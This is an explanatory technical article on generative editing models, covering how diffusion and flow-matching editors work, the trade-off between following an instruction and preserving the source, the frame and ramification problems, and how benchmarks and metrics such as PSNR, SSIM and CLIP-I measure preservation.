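# Preserving the input and following the instruction in generative editing models

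## How editing models work and the two ways they fail

A generative editing model takes an existing work, such as a photograph, document or computer program, along with an instruction in ordinary language, and produces a new version with the requested change. Photo apps, chatbots and programming tools offer such models. Users usually want that change and nothing else, so a model can fail by not making the change or by altering something that should have stayed the same.

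Suppose someone uploads a portrait and types "add glasses to this portrait". A good output shows the same face, hair and skin, with glasses on. The model can fail by adding the glasses but also slightly changing the hairline and smoothing the skin, or by returning the portrait unchanged.

The uploaded portrait is the *source*, which is the image, text or program that the model has to edit. The typed request is the *instruction*. The output with glasses and altered hair shows *over-editing*, in which the model makes the requested edit but also adds *side effects*, changes that the instruction neither requested nor implied. *Under-editing* means leaving the requested change undone or half done, for instance by drawing faint frames that stop short of the ears. The portrait returned without glasses is the extreme case, an *unchanged return*, in which the output is identical or nearly identical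 to the source.

*Instruction following* is how fully the output makes the requested change, and *preservation* is how well it keeps everything the instruction does not require it to change. An edit can be excellent in one respect and still be useless. For example, a model asked to add glasses to a person in a photo might return the photo unchanged, which preserves everything but ignores the instruction. It might also return a picture of someone else in glasses, which largely follows the instruction but preserves almost nothing.

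*Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes edits that change more than was requested: adding glasses disturbs the subject's hair and skin, recoloring a car redraws the background, and removing a sign shifts the lighting of the whole scene. The paper sorts faults into unimplemented changes and unintended changes and keeps a separate list for each. Separate lists are sensible because an editor can make both mistakes in one edit, leaving out the glasses and also altering the hair. An editor can also carry out a request but change something nearby, as when the paper's own improved editor responds to "Include a delicious cake" by adding a cake and replacing the dish that was already on the table.

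### From noise to a picture

Many image editors generate images by diffusion or the closely related method of flow matching. Both methods turn random noise into a picture in small steps, and both usually work on a compressed version of the picture. An autoencoder, which is a pair of networks, does the compression. Its encoder turns an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the *latent representation* or latent, and its decoder turns such a grid back into pixels. Working on the latent takes much less computation than working on every pixel.

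Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, set out a flow-matching editor from the company Black Forest Labs. Its training data are triples: a source y, an instruction c, and a target x, the picture that a correct edit should yield. Training mixes the target's latent with random noise ε in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

zₜ = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean target, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t, the source and the instruction. It has to predict ε − x, the direction from the target to the noise, which goes by the name of velocity. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction,

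‖v(zₜ, t, y, c) − (ε − x)‖²

averaged over many triples, noise samples and values of t. When t is close to 1 the mixture holds almost no trace of the target, so the network can keep its error down only by working out from the source and the instruction what the target should look like.

To make an edit, the system runs this process in reverse, starting from pure noise at t = 1. The network predicts a velocity, and the system takes a short step in the opposite direction, toward a cleaner latent, repeating this until t reaches 0. The decoder then turns the latent into pixels. Each prediction also gives an estimate of the finished picture, because subtracting t·v from zₜ leaves x if v is right. *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026), which adapts a model of the same family, computes this one-step estimate during generation. Batifol and colleagues report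 that sampling usually takes 50 to 250 runs of the network. With extra training to reduce the number of steps, Kontext produces a 1024 by 1024 pixel image in three to five seconds.

The older diffusion editors run much the same loop, but the network in *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) predicts the added noise instead of a velocity.

Editors differ more in how the source gets into the network. Brooks and colleagues stacked the source's latent onto the noisy latent as extra input channels, so each position in the new picture is paired with the same position in the old one. Kontext represents both pictures as sequences of tokens, small units that the network processes together, and appends the source's tokens to those of the new picture. A constant offset in the position codes distinguishes the two pictures while preserving each token's row and column. Attention updates each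 token with a weighted mix of the others, so any part of the new picture can draw on any part of the source. Batifol and colleagues also tried channel stacking, but it performed worse in initial experiments.

### Why the model redraws the whole picture

Every position in the new latent begins as noise, in the background as well as at the bridge of the nose. The loop never copies the source into the output, and the source only influences what the network predicts at each position. Hair in an edited portrait therefore matches the source only if the network predicts matching hair. *Boosting Monocular Metric Depth Estimation via Bokeh Rendering* (2025) accordingly classifies Kontext's editing as conditional generation rather than masked inpainting, the older practice of filling in a marked region.

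InstructPix2Pix, for example, learned to preserve the source image entirely from its training data. Brooks and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from captions, and added input channels for the source with all their weights set to zero. The source therefore had no effect on the output at the first step of training.

Those examples were hard to get because a text-to-image model can produce very different pictures from similar captions. Brooks and colleagues note that a caption asking for a cat and one asking for a black cat can produce animals that look nothing alike. To make before-and-after pairs that differ only in the edit, they used Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses some of the attention weights from one generation in the other. The right amount of reuse depends on the edit, since replacing an object with one of a different shape requires less reuse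 than a small adjustment does. They therefore generated 100 pairs of images for each pair of captions, varied the amount of reuse at random, and kept the pairs in which the change between the images matched the change between the captions. The resulting dataset held more than 450,000 examples.

Weakening the training data moved the editor toward one failure or the other. Without the filter, its outputs resembled their sources less. With a smaller dataset, it tended to make only subtle or stylistic adjustments, so its outputs stayed close to their sources but lacked larger edits. Even the full version sometimes changed far too much or failed to isolate the object named in the instruction. These results describe tendencies over many images for one early editor, but they do show that a model has to learn both when to copy the source and when to depart from it.

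Kontext's developers also started with a text-to-image model, but they then trained it on a much larger set of millions of curated examples. Chen and colleagues observe that editing models of this kind have no explicit training objective for keeping edits to the intended area, which is treated as a by-product of training, and that backgrounds still change unintentionally.

Researchers can supply such an objective with a *judge model*, a vision-language or language model that scores or describes an edit. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the higher-scoring kinds more likely. Chen and colleagues combine the two by having a judge model list the requested changes that each candidate edit missed and the unintended changes it made. They use these lists as training rewards, which create new difficulties.

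Compression causes a further loss that better prediction can't remove. Batifol and colleagues encoded and decoded 4,096 images with several autoencoders, making no edits, and compared the results with the originals. They measured pixel error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic score where higher is better. Kontext's autoencoder averaged 31.1 decibels and an early Stable Diffusion one averaged 25.0. On the usual 0 to 255 scale for pixel brightness, those scores mean typical errors of about 7 and 14 levels. An editor that decodes its whole output from a latent will therefore alter pixels all over the picture even when it makes no edit, though often too slightly for anyone to notice. This is why the definition of an unchanged return has to include the words "or nearly so".

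In some editors, an *edit mask*, the region that the user marks for the change, does not protect everything outside it. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation, masking in the company's GPT Image models works entirely through the prompt, and the model may not follow the mask's exact shape. A reply in the developer forum thread *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api* attributes the problem in the older GPT Image 1 to the model regenerating the whole image and redrawing the unmasked part as closely as it can. This explanation fits the behavior OpenAI describes, but the documentation does not confirm it.

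### Rewriting text and applying patches

Language models that rewrite documents or programs have a similar problem. They write one token at a time, which may be a word, part of a word or a short piece of code, and compute each token from the instruction, the source and the tokens already written. Batifol and colleagues note that some image editors inside large multimodal systems are also autoregressive, meaning that they build a picture piece by piece in this way. If a model is asked to correct one date in a ten-page contract and returns the full text, it has to write all ten pages again, and in any clause it could swap in a near-synonym or drop a comma.

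Because tokens are discrete, a correctly copied token is identical to the original, whereas an image that passes through a latent comes back at least slightly different. A text model can therefore preserve its input perfectly, but only if it copies thousands of tokens in a row correctly. If it copied each token correctly with a probability of 0.9999, independently of the others, it would copy a 5,000-token document without error only about 61% of the time. This probability is invented and real errors are not independent, but small risks per token do add up over a long file.

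Patch tools avoid the recopying. The model writes only the new passage and marks where it belongs, often by quoting the lines it replaces. Ordinary software then applies this patch to a stored copy of the original, so the text outside the patch stays identical.

That protects the file's text, but not necessarily what the file does. A patch can cover more lines than the task needs, or change a function that the rest of the program depends on. It can also under-edit. It may correct the date in one place and miss it in another, or misquote the old lines, in which case a strict tool won't apply the patch and the user gets the file back unchanged.

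Images have a rough equivalent. When a region must stay identical down to the pixel, OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* recommends compositing the approved edit into the original image instead of relying on the prompt. For the portrait, this would mean cutting the glasses and a little surrounding skin out of the model's output and laying them over the stored photograph, which leaves the hair unchanged. But if the new glasses cast a shadow on the cheek outside the pasted area, the shadow is lost, so someone still has to decide how much of the picture the edit may change.

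### Editors in use in late 2026

OpenAI's current image editor, GPT-Image-2.6, comes in two versions, Flare and Sunburst. OpenAI released it on November 4 and reports that the company's total output is 4 billion images a week, counting both new pictures and edits (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). Google's editors are called Nano Banana. Version 2.1 reached the Google Pics app in mid-November (Gangwar, *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, 2026), and Alessio and Segaran announced its successor, Nano Banana 3, on December 8 (*Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*, 2026). Midjourney's *Edit Model*, which works with versions 8.1 and 8.2 of the company's image generator, accepts written instructions, up to four reference images and marked areas. Ideogram advertises that its version 4.6 makes edits that leave the rest of the image untouched. Kontext is older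 than all of these, but researchers, including Chen and colleagues, still build on it.

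## What an instruction permits: requested changes, implied changes and side effects

An editing model has to make some changes that the instruction doesn't mention and avoid others. If asked to add glasses to a portrait, it should also add the shadow they cast, but it should not smooth the skin.

### Three classes of change

Each difference between an output and its source is a *requested change*, an *implied change* or a *side effect*. A requested change is named in the instruction. An implied change is not named, but the requested change would be wrong or incomplete without it. Any other difference is a side effect. A rough test for an implied change is to undo it and see whether the picture looks wrong. Suppose an editor asked to add glasses to a portrait also adds their shadow and smooths the skin. The glasses seem to float without the shadow, so the shadow is an implied change. Undoing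 the smoothing makes nothing look wrong, so the smoothing is a side effect. Failing to make an implied change, such as deleting an object but leaving its shadow, counts as under-editing.

Gui (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, gives a similar definition for edits to the text in images. Gui defines an implicit constraint as an unstated condition that arises from a dependency between the edited element and something else in the image, and that people would reasonably expect to hold after the edit. What people would "reasonably expect" can be disputed even when the edit involves only simple arithmetic. In one example, a poster reads "50% OFF" next to a price tag of $50, and the user wants the discount changed to 30%. If $50 was the sale price, the full price was $100 and the tag should now read $70. If $50 was the price before the discount, the tag should stay the same.

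The same change can be a side effect under one instruction and the requested change under another. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the open editor Qwen-Image-Edit beautifying a person while it adds something else to the scene. The retouching is a side effect there, but it would have been the requested change if the user had typed "make her look better". Papers on removing objects from video, including *BeyondMasks* (Ekin, Sanli and colleagues, 2026), sometimes use "side effects" in nearly the opposite sense, for the shadows and reflections that have to disappear with the object.

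A rule that lets an editor change only the named object works for recoloring a mug but not for removing one that casts a shadow. *GIE-Bench* (Qian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds a preservation score on this rule. *FreeDeshadow* (2026) points out that the region that has to change can be separate from the object a user names. According to *GeoRemover* (2025), editors trained to change only the masked area leave shadows and reflections behind, while those trained with looser masks may erase other objects.

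### Five hard cases

People can accept these definitions and still disagree about which changes a request implies. On a strict reading, a change is implied only if the picture would contradict the request without it. On a permissive reading, changes that usually accompany the requested one are also implied.

| Instruction | A strict reading preserves | A permissive reading preserves |
|---|---|---|
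| "Remove the lamp" | All other objects, and the light from all other sources | The objects and layout, with a brighter exposure if the room would be too dark |
| "Make it winter" | Every person and object, including summer clothes | The place, the people's identities and the camera angle |
| "Replace the background" | The subject exactly as photographed, including the light on it | The subject's identity, pose and clothes, under new light |
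| "Include a delicious cake" | Every dish already on the table | The table, the room and the people |
| "Make her look better" | Her face, body, hair and clothes | Enough of her features for people to recognize her |

Under both readings, removing the lamp also means removing its shadow and its light. The difficulty is identifying which light comes from the lamp. *EffectLearner* (2026) describes how to do this for video by first establishing whether the object emits, blocks or reflects light, then separating its glow, color cast and lit areas from what other sources contribute. If the lamp was the only light in the room, following the instruction strictly would produce a nearly black picture, which few users would want.

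A floor lamp may also have dented the carpet. Ekin and colleagues define removal as recovering the scene as it would be if the object had never been present, so the carpet should be smooth. If removal means that somebody has just carried the lamp out of the room, the dent should stay. Their formula does not settle whether the dent should stay. It treats a video frame as R(S, O), where S is the physical state of the scene, O is the object and R turns the two into an image. The target is R(S, ∅), the same scene without the object. Holding S fixed would keep footprints and displaced objects, because they are part of S, but Ekin and colleagues want those to disappear too.

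"Make it winter" permits changes almost everywhere. Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *PICABench*, a benchmark of physical realism, require light, shadows, vegetation and surfaces to change together with the season. Changes to what people do because of the cold, such as wearing warmer clothes, are disputed. A summer dress in the snow is odd but not impossible. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Edit Correct?*, require edits to clothing to suit the scene's weather and season, but this leaves open whether changing the season should also change the clothes people are already wearing.

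Replacing a background creates a conflict between realism and fidelity to the input. A subject photographed at noon looks pasted in when the new background is a sunset. Relighting the subject fixes that but alters it all over, which would count as damage under a rule that permits changes only to the background. The right choice depends on what the picture is for. A shop selling the subject's jacket needs the jacket's color to stay exact, while a designer making a film poster probably wants the sunset's light to fall on it.

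Chen and colleagues' editor replaced the dish when it added the cake. They call the instruction ambiguous but still count the result as a failure. The word "include" suggests an addition, which favors the strict reading. If the table were full, the editor would have to make room for the cake, but moving the dish would be enough, and deleting it would go further than the request required.

"Make her look better" is the hardest of the five because it names no feature. One person might brighten the photograph and another might slim the face. The undo test doesn't help, since a picture could lack any given retouch and still answer the request.

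### Minimal change as a causal principle

Chen and colleagues base their work on what they call a causal principle of minimal change, under which an intervention alters only the intended attributes. An attribute is any feature that can take different values, such as the color of a wall. The principle comes from causal inference, the study of what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. Its more exact form there is that an intervention replaces the rule that determines one variable and leaves the rules for all the others unchanged.

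Suppose the brightness of a wall is W = L + A, where L is the light from the lamp and A is the light from everything else. Removing the lamp sets L to 0, so W falls to A, but the rule for W doesn't change. "Leave everything else the same" could mean keeping the other values, in which case the wall must stay bright, or keeping the rules that determine them, in which case it must get darker. Only the second meaning allows implied changes, which are changes to values that depend on the one the user changed. The price tag example works the same way, except that the values are linked by arithmetic instead of physics.

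The objection is that this requires a list of attributes and the dependencies between them, and neither is in the instruction. "Remove the lamp" contains nothing about the wall, or about whether the lamp was on. The list is also a matter of choice. Hair could be one attribute or three (length, color and style), and the number of changes in an edit depends on which is chosen. Earlier causal methods took the list from datasets with labeled attributes, or from pairs of examples showing the same thing with and without an intervention. Chen and colleagues describe such data as expensive or generally unavailable. In their own method, a language model removes requested or directly implied changes from the judge model's lists of unintended changes. The line between an implied change and a side effect therefore depends on that language model's judgment.

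Gui tested whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o, could name an edit's dependencies, meaning what else in the picture would need to change. The test had 461 edits with 776 annotated dependencies. Without help, the models named 46% on average. When the prompt listed the dependencies, they recognized 94%. Three people working without help on 100 of the cases named 67%, compared with 45% for the models, counted the same way. Telling the models to search for dependencies raised their average to 62%, but their edit plans did not improve, because the longer lists also contained false dependencies. Gui tested written answers, not edited images, and the models are no longer the newest. Still, the results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in noticing a dependency rather than understanding it.

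### The frame problem and the ramification problem

Artificial intelligence researchers met this difficulty long before image editors existed. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes published *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, about programs that use logic to work out what their actions will do. They described the world with *fluents*, which are conditions that can change over time, such as the lamp being on the table. An axiom for painting a wall might state that the wall becomes blue. That axiom doesn't imply that the lamp stays on the table, so the program needs another axiom for the lamp, and more for the rug and the window. With n actions and m fluents, it may need up to n × m of these axioms. For 100 actions and 1,000 fluents that makes 100,000, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves a fluent unchanged. The *frame problem* is how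 to state what an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate axiom for each case.

The natural approach of assuming that things stay as they are unless something changes them, and preferring the account of events with the fewest changes, does not always give the right answer. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale, found a counterexample. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a turkey called Fred. In the expected story, the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. In another, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each story has one change after the loading, so we cannot pick the right one by counting changes.

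Ray Reiter proposed a different solution in 1991, with one axiom for each fluent:

F holds after an action ⇔ the action makes F true, or F held before and the action does not make it false.

This needs m axioms instead of n × m, but each axiom has to cover every action that affects its fluent.

The *ramification problem* is how to work out an action's indirect effects. Taking away a chair affects a cup standing on it, although a rule for moving chairs may not mention cups. Assuming that everything else stays as it is would leave the cup in mid-air, so a program has to identify what depends on the chair before it treats the rest as unchanged.

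The frame problem and the ramification problem both arise in image editing. An editor that redraws the whole picture faces the frame problem, because nothing guarantees that the background stays the same. Pasting the original back outside the edited region solves the frame problem but not the ramification problem. If the edit removes a lamp, for example, the lamp's glow stays on the wall. A neural network has no hand-written axioms to handle these problems, so it has to learn in training what should stay the same and what else should change as a result of an edit.

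### Tests of shadows, reflections and support

PICABench has 900 edits covering eight kinds of physical effect, including shadows, reflections, light sources and support. Annotators marked the places where evidence of each effect should appear, such as a mirror or the ground under an object. GPT-5 drafted four or five yes-or-no questions per edit, people checked them, and a judge model answered them for each edited image. The score is the share of the judge's answers that match the reference. GPT-Image-1.5 came first with 67.05%, and Kontext scored 48.93%. GPT-Image-1.5 did best on changes to a whole scene, such as a new season (74.39%), and worst on causality (58.51%), which includes whether objects have something to rest on.

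Those scores come from short instructions. When Pu and colleagues described the expected result in the prompt, the open model Bagel rose from 45.07% to 65.61%, but its preservation outside the edited region fell from 28.42 to 15.20 decibels, which means the typical error rose from roughly 10 brightness levels to 44. They attribute the fall to a trade-off between realism and preservation. Some of the fall may be legitimate, since light from a new lamp should spread beyond the edited region. The drop also varies considerably between models. GPT-Image-1.5 gained nine points and lost only about two decibels.

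Ding and colleagues report much lower scores. Each of their 1,000 edits has an unstated requirement. For example, "make it look like this man has finished shaving" requires removing both the foam and the stubble. A judge model passes or fails each edit as a whole. The best of 12 editors passed 21.0% of the physics cases and 16.3% of those about weather, season or time of day. Kontext passed 15.4% of the physics cases, less than a third of its PICABench score. The scoring probably explains part of this gap, because PICABench gives credit for each correct detail. Most of the editors in both tests date from 2025, and neither set of results covers GPT-Image-2.6 or Nano Banana 3.

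Deleting an object is easier than deleting its effects. Ekin and colleagues assembled 180 pairs of videos, half real and half synthetic, showing a scene with and without an object. A judge model scored each edited video separately for removing the object and for removing its effects. The six strongest methods averaged 3.55 for removing objects that emit light, the highest object-removal score of any category, but only 2.25 for removing the light. For still images, *From Statics to Dynamics* (2026) reports that physics-aware training raised Qwen-Image-Edit from 61.19% to 76.16% on light-source effects and from 48.95% to 59.23% on causality. The figures before training match Qwen-Image-Edit's scores on PICABench.

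Editors also differ in how they handle objects that lose their support. In *DOMINO*, Sung, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared several editors on removing a chair that held a cup and some books. Two left the objects floating and a third deleted them. DOMINO, which first writes a plan of what to update and what to preserve, put them on the floor. In a study with 30 edits, people rated DOMINO's physical plausibility at 4.34 out of 5, compared with 3.29 for the best of three other editors. Putting the cup on the floor makes sense if someone takes the chair away now. If the chair had never been there, the cup would presumably be somewhere else, and the photograph doesn't show where.

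To score such cases, Sung and colleagues staged 151 sequences of edits with real objects and photographed the scene after each step. Each photograph shows one actual result, but the same edit can have other possible results. A cup, for example, can land in more than one place.

An instruction can also introduce a rule that contradicts ordinary physics, and a correct edit then has to follow that rule and its consequences. *PhyEditBench* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) includes 35 such cases, along with 238 cases taken from real videos, each annotated with things that must not change, such as the viewpoint. Neither commercial nor open editors handled the invented-rule cases reliably.

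### When two readings are reasonable

Ding and colleagues discarded requests with ambiguous targets when they built their benchmark, and Qian and colleagues filtered out ambiguous instructions. This makes scoring easier but leaves out requests that users do make. People also differ over what a clear request implies. Gui's three annotators each named between 64% and 70% of the dependencies in the reference lists. They may have overlooked the rest, or thought those parts of the picture could stay as they were.

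If the cake request could reasonably mean either adding a cake beside the dish or replacing the dish with a cake, each reading has its own minimal edit, and no single picture can satisfy both. Adding the cake beside the dish changes less, but that is an advantage only if the user wanted to keep the dish. A compromise can be worse than either choice, as when an editor only partly relights a subject, so that it matches neither the old background nor the new one. Even a single reading may allow several equally small edits, since the cake could go on either side of the dish.

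The user can settle whether the dish should stay by adding "keep the dish", and an editor can ask about it or offer both versions. Without that information, both pictures are acceptable, and a test that uses only one reference image will count one of them as wrong.

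## Measuring what was preserved

A preservation score compares an edited picture with either the source or a *reference*, an example of a correct edit that someone made in advance. The comparison can cover the whole picture or only the part outside an edit mask. These choices matter as much as the formula, and with some of them an editor that does nothing gets the best score.

### Differences between pixels

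The simplest measure is L1, the average absolute difference between matching pixels. For two images S and T, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, with three color channels and brightness running from 0 to 1,

L1(S, T) = (1 / 3HW) · Σ |S − T|

where the sum covers every pixel and channel. Identical images score 0. The mean squared error (MSE) squares each difference before averaging. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), the decibel score that Batifol and colleagues used for autoencoders, puts the MSE on a logarithmic scale:

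PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

PSNR squares each pixel's error, so it penalizes concentrated damage more than L1 does. Suppose one editor brightens a whole photograph by 2 levels out of 255, and another changes 1% of the pixels by 200 levels. L1 is the same for both, but PSNR is 42 decibels for the first and 22 for the second. Neither formula considers what the pixels depict, so damage to a patch of sky can score the same as damage to somebody's eyes.

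PSNR is awkward to average because its logarithm makes the value infinite for an exact copy, which has an MSE of 0. *Refinement Is Inherently Editable* (2026) and *One Evaluation Is Enough* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both average only the finite values, so a perfectly preserved background does not raise an editor's average.

Averaging the PSNR of each image also gives a different result from averaging the errors first and then converting to PSNR. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin, 2026) reports a mean squared error of 1,882, on the 0 to 255 scale, for the open editor FLUX2-Klein 4B. That converts to 15.4 decibels, but the editor's average PSNR is 20.88. A few badly altered images can dominate the mean error, while the logarithm in PSNR limits their effect on the average PSNR.

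### Structure and learned features

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows instead of single pixels. For matching windows x and y,

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

Here μ is a window's mean brightness, σ² is its variance and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when light and dark fall in the same places in both windows. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable when a window is nearly black or nearly uniform. The score for a picture is the average over its windows, and identical pictures score 1. Brightening a window evenly changes only its mean, so it lowers SSIM slightly, while blurring removes the window's pattern and lowers SSIM much more.

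Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both pictures through a neural network trained to recognize images, then compares the network's internal features:

LPIPS(S, T) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) · Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (φₗ(S) − φₗ(T))‖²

The outer sum runs over layers l and the inner sum over positions in each layer. φₗ is the normalized features at one position, and wₗ is the weights fitted to human judgments of similarity. Lower scores are better. LPIPS usually matches human judgments more closely than pixel error does, but it still averages over the picture, so damage to a small area has little effect on the score.

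CLIP-I and DINO reduce each picture to a single list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the two embeddings by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. CLIP-I takes its embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. DINO is a network trained on pictures alone. Some papers report DINO *distance* instead, where lower is better.

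An embedding of this kind records roughly what a picture contains and loses much of the detail. Troeshestova and colleagues tested an extreme setting in which FLUX2-Klein 4B stops using the source after five of its 50 steps and draws the rest from a caption. Average SSIM outside the edit mask fell from 0.805 to 0.54, and PSNR fell from 20.88 to 9.21 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 88 brightness levels. CLIP similarity between the whole output and the source fell only from 0.913 to 0.861. A difference of a few hundredths in CLIP-I can therefore accompany a very large difference in how much of the source was preserved.

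### Whole-image scores and masked scores

A metric that compares the whole output with its source counts the requested change as damage. *h-Edit* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025) points out that whole-image DINO distance can be poor when an editor correctly removes an object or recolors a background and preserves everything else perfectly. Many researchers therefore score only the region outside an edit mask.

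The two kinds of score can rank editors differently. *RIDGE* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six editing methods on PIE-Bench++, a benchmark whose edits can involve several objects and attributes. FlowAlign scored best outside the mask, with a PSNR of 26.38 decibels and an LPIPS of 0.059, but came fourth on whole-image DINO distance, at 0.474. The RIDGE method had the best DINO distance, at 0.371, but its PSNR outside the mask was only 24.01 decibels. The measures cover different regions and use different features, so these results don't show which difference caused the disagreement.

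Results from papers with different scoring code are hard to compare, because even the same measure can give different numbers for the same output. To score the region outside a mask, Jiang and colleagues black out the masked pixels in both pictures, add up the squared errors and divide by the size of the whole picture. *Efficient and Faithful High-Resolution Image Editing with Sparse Cross-Resolution Denoising* (2026) divides by the size of the unmasked region. If the mask covers half the picture, the first method gives half the error and 3 decibels more PSNR. With SSIM, a window at the edge of the mask can also include pixels from both sides. The second paper shrinks the scored region by the radius of a window to avoid this.

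Even when preservation is measured only outside a mask, an editor can get a perfect score by returning the input unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that two of the methods they tested, PnP Inversion and Noise Map Guidance, often reconstructed the original on difficult edits and so scored high on preservation.

### An editor that does nothing

In *LUSD*, Chinchuthakun, Rewatbowornwong and colleagues (2025) tested this problem directly on the MagicBrush test set. Each of its 1,053 examples has a source image, an instruction and one reference image, which crowd workers made by repainting a masked region with OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Earlier papers had measured preservation by comparing an editor's output with that reference. Chinchuthakun and colleagues scored seven editors this way and added an eighth entry, "Do Nothing", which returns the source unchanged.

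| Method | L1 (lower is better) | CLIP-I (higher is better) | DINO (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Nothing | 0.037 | 0.943 | 0.917 |
| CDS | 0.061 | 0.931 | 0.902 |
| LUSD | 0.063 | 0.900 | 0.853 |
| DDS | 0.066 | 0.920 | 0.886 |
| HIVE | 0.090 | 0.893 | 0.824 |
| SBP | 0.095 | 0.825 | 0.752 |
| LEDITS++ | 0.097 | 0.864 | 0.775 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.147 | 0.782 | 0.607 |

Do Nothing came first on all three measures because the workers made each reference by repainting one region of the source. The untouched source therefore already matches the reference almost everywhere else.

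If the instruction is to put a hat on a table and the reference has the hat on the left, the untouched photograph differs from the reference only where the hat should be. If an editor paints an equally good hat on the right, its output differs in two places, because the hat on the left is missing and there is an extra one on the right. If each place contributes the same error, the correct edit has twice the L1 of no edit. An editor can beat Do Nothing only if its hat matches the reference hat closely enough in appearance and position to make up for any damage elsewhere. Chinchuthakun and colleagues add that DINO is sensitive to differences between objects of the same kind, so it may also penalize a hat in the right place for being a different hat.

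Compression probably widens the gap, because all seven editors pass the picture through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, while Do Nothing returns the original file.

The bias also affects how the real editors rank. CDS came closest to Do Nothing on every measure, and Chinchuthakun and colleagues report that it typically returns an almost unchanged picture when an edit is complex. *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (2025) likewise concludes that LPIPS, CLIP-I, DINO and L2 (similar to L1, but based on squared differences) favor outputs that preserve too much.

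Human raters can also favor methods that change little. In the LUSD study, crowd workers comparing LUSD with CDS on edits other than adding an object preferred the CDS background in 61% of cases and the CDS output overall in 55%. Chinchuthakun and colleagues attribute this to complex edits that both methods failed, where LUSD sometimes left visible flaws and CDS barely changed the image. Their remedy is to compare preservation only among outputs that follow the instruction to about the same degree, which also requires measuring instruction following.

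### When SSIM and a judge model disagree

Unlike these formulas, a judge model can take the instruction into account. Troeshestova and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the source, the output and the instruction, and asked it to rate preservation from 0 to 10. They told it to penalize only unnecessary changes to unrelated content and to ignore whether the edit had succeeded. On GIE-Bench, they used these ratings and SSIM outside the mask to check whether three editors preserved less when ignoring the source for six of their 50 steps.

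| Editor | SSIM, normal editing | SSIM, source ignored for six steps | Judge, normal editing | Judge, source ignored for six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX2-Klein 4B | 0.805 | 0.781 | 7.65 | 7.57 |
| FLUX2-Klein 9B | 0.939 | 0.899 | 8.70 | 8.54 |
| BAGEL | 0.960 | 0.952 | 7.90 | 7.86 |

SSIM fell by a statistically significant amount for all three editors, but the judge's score did not. That doesn't prove preservation stayed the same. For FLUX2-Klein 9B, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the judge's score runs from a loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.02. Which editor preserves the input best also depends on the measure. BAGEL has the highest SSIM, but the judge rates FLUX2-Klein 9B 0.8 points higher than BAGEL.

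Although a small drop in SSIM may be invisible, a large one usually means real damage. Across many settings of FLUX2-Klein 4B, the judge's score stayed nearly level as SSIM varied, but dropped once SSIM fell below about 0.76. *DuET* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, put the turning point at 0.786. In one setting, ignoring the source for ten steps in the middle of sampling cut SSIM by 0.057 and the judge's score by 0.34, both significant losses.

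Troeshestova and colleagues think slight movement explains the small drops. Drawing part of the picture from a caption can shift or resize objects a little, and SSIM falls sharply under small shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

For example, suppose a shirt has one-pixel-wide stripes that alternate between brightness 0.4 and 0.6. If the shirt moves sideways by one pixel, each light stripe lands where a dark one was. The mean and variance of a window stay the same, but the covariance changes from +0.01 to −0.01. With the usual constants, SSIM drops from 1 to about −0.91, although a viewer would see the same shirt. PSNR drops to 14 decibels. The same shift has little effect in a clear sky, where neighboring pixels are nearly equal, so the penalty depends on how much fine texture, such as grass, hair or brickwork, the background has.

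This explanation is plausible, but a judge model could also give steady scores because it fails to detect real damage. Aligning each output with its source before computing SSIM would help distinguish the two possibilities. Troeshestova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested how closely either of their measures agrees with human judgment here.

### Digits, logos and faces

The opposite error occurs when a tiny change in pixels alters something important. For example, an editor might recolor the wall in a 1024 by 1024 pixel photograph and also turn a 3 on a price tag into an 8, which changes about 200 pixels from white to black. If the rest of the region outside the mask is identical, L1 is about 0.0002 and PSNR is about 37 decibels. Kontext's autoencoder averaged 31.1 decibels with no edit at all, so by PSNR the picture with the wrong price is better preserved. A logo with one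 altered letter would score about as well. A program that reads the text before and after the edit could catch both errors, which an average over pixels will miss.

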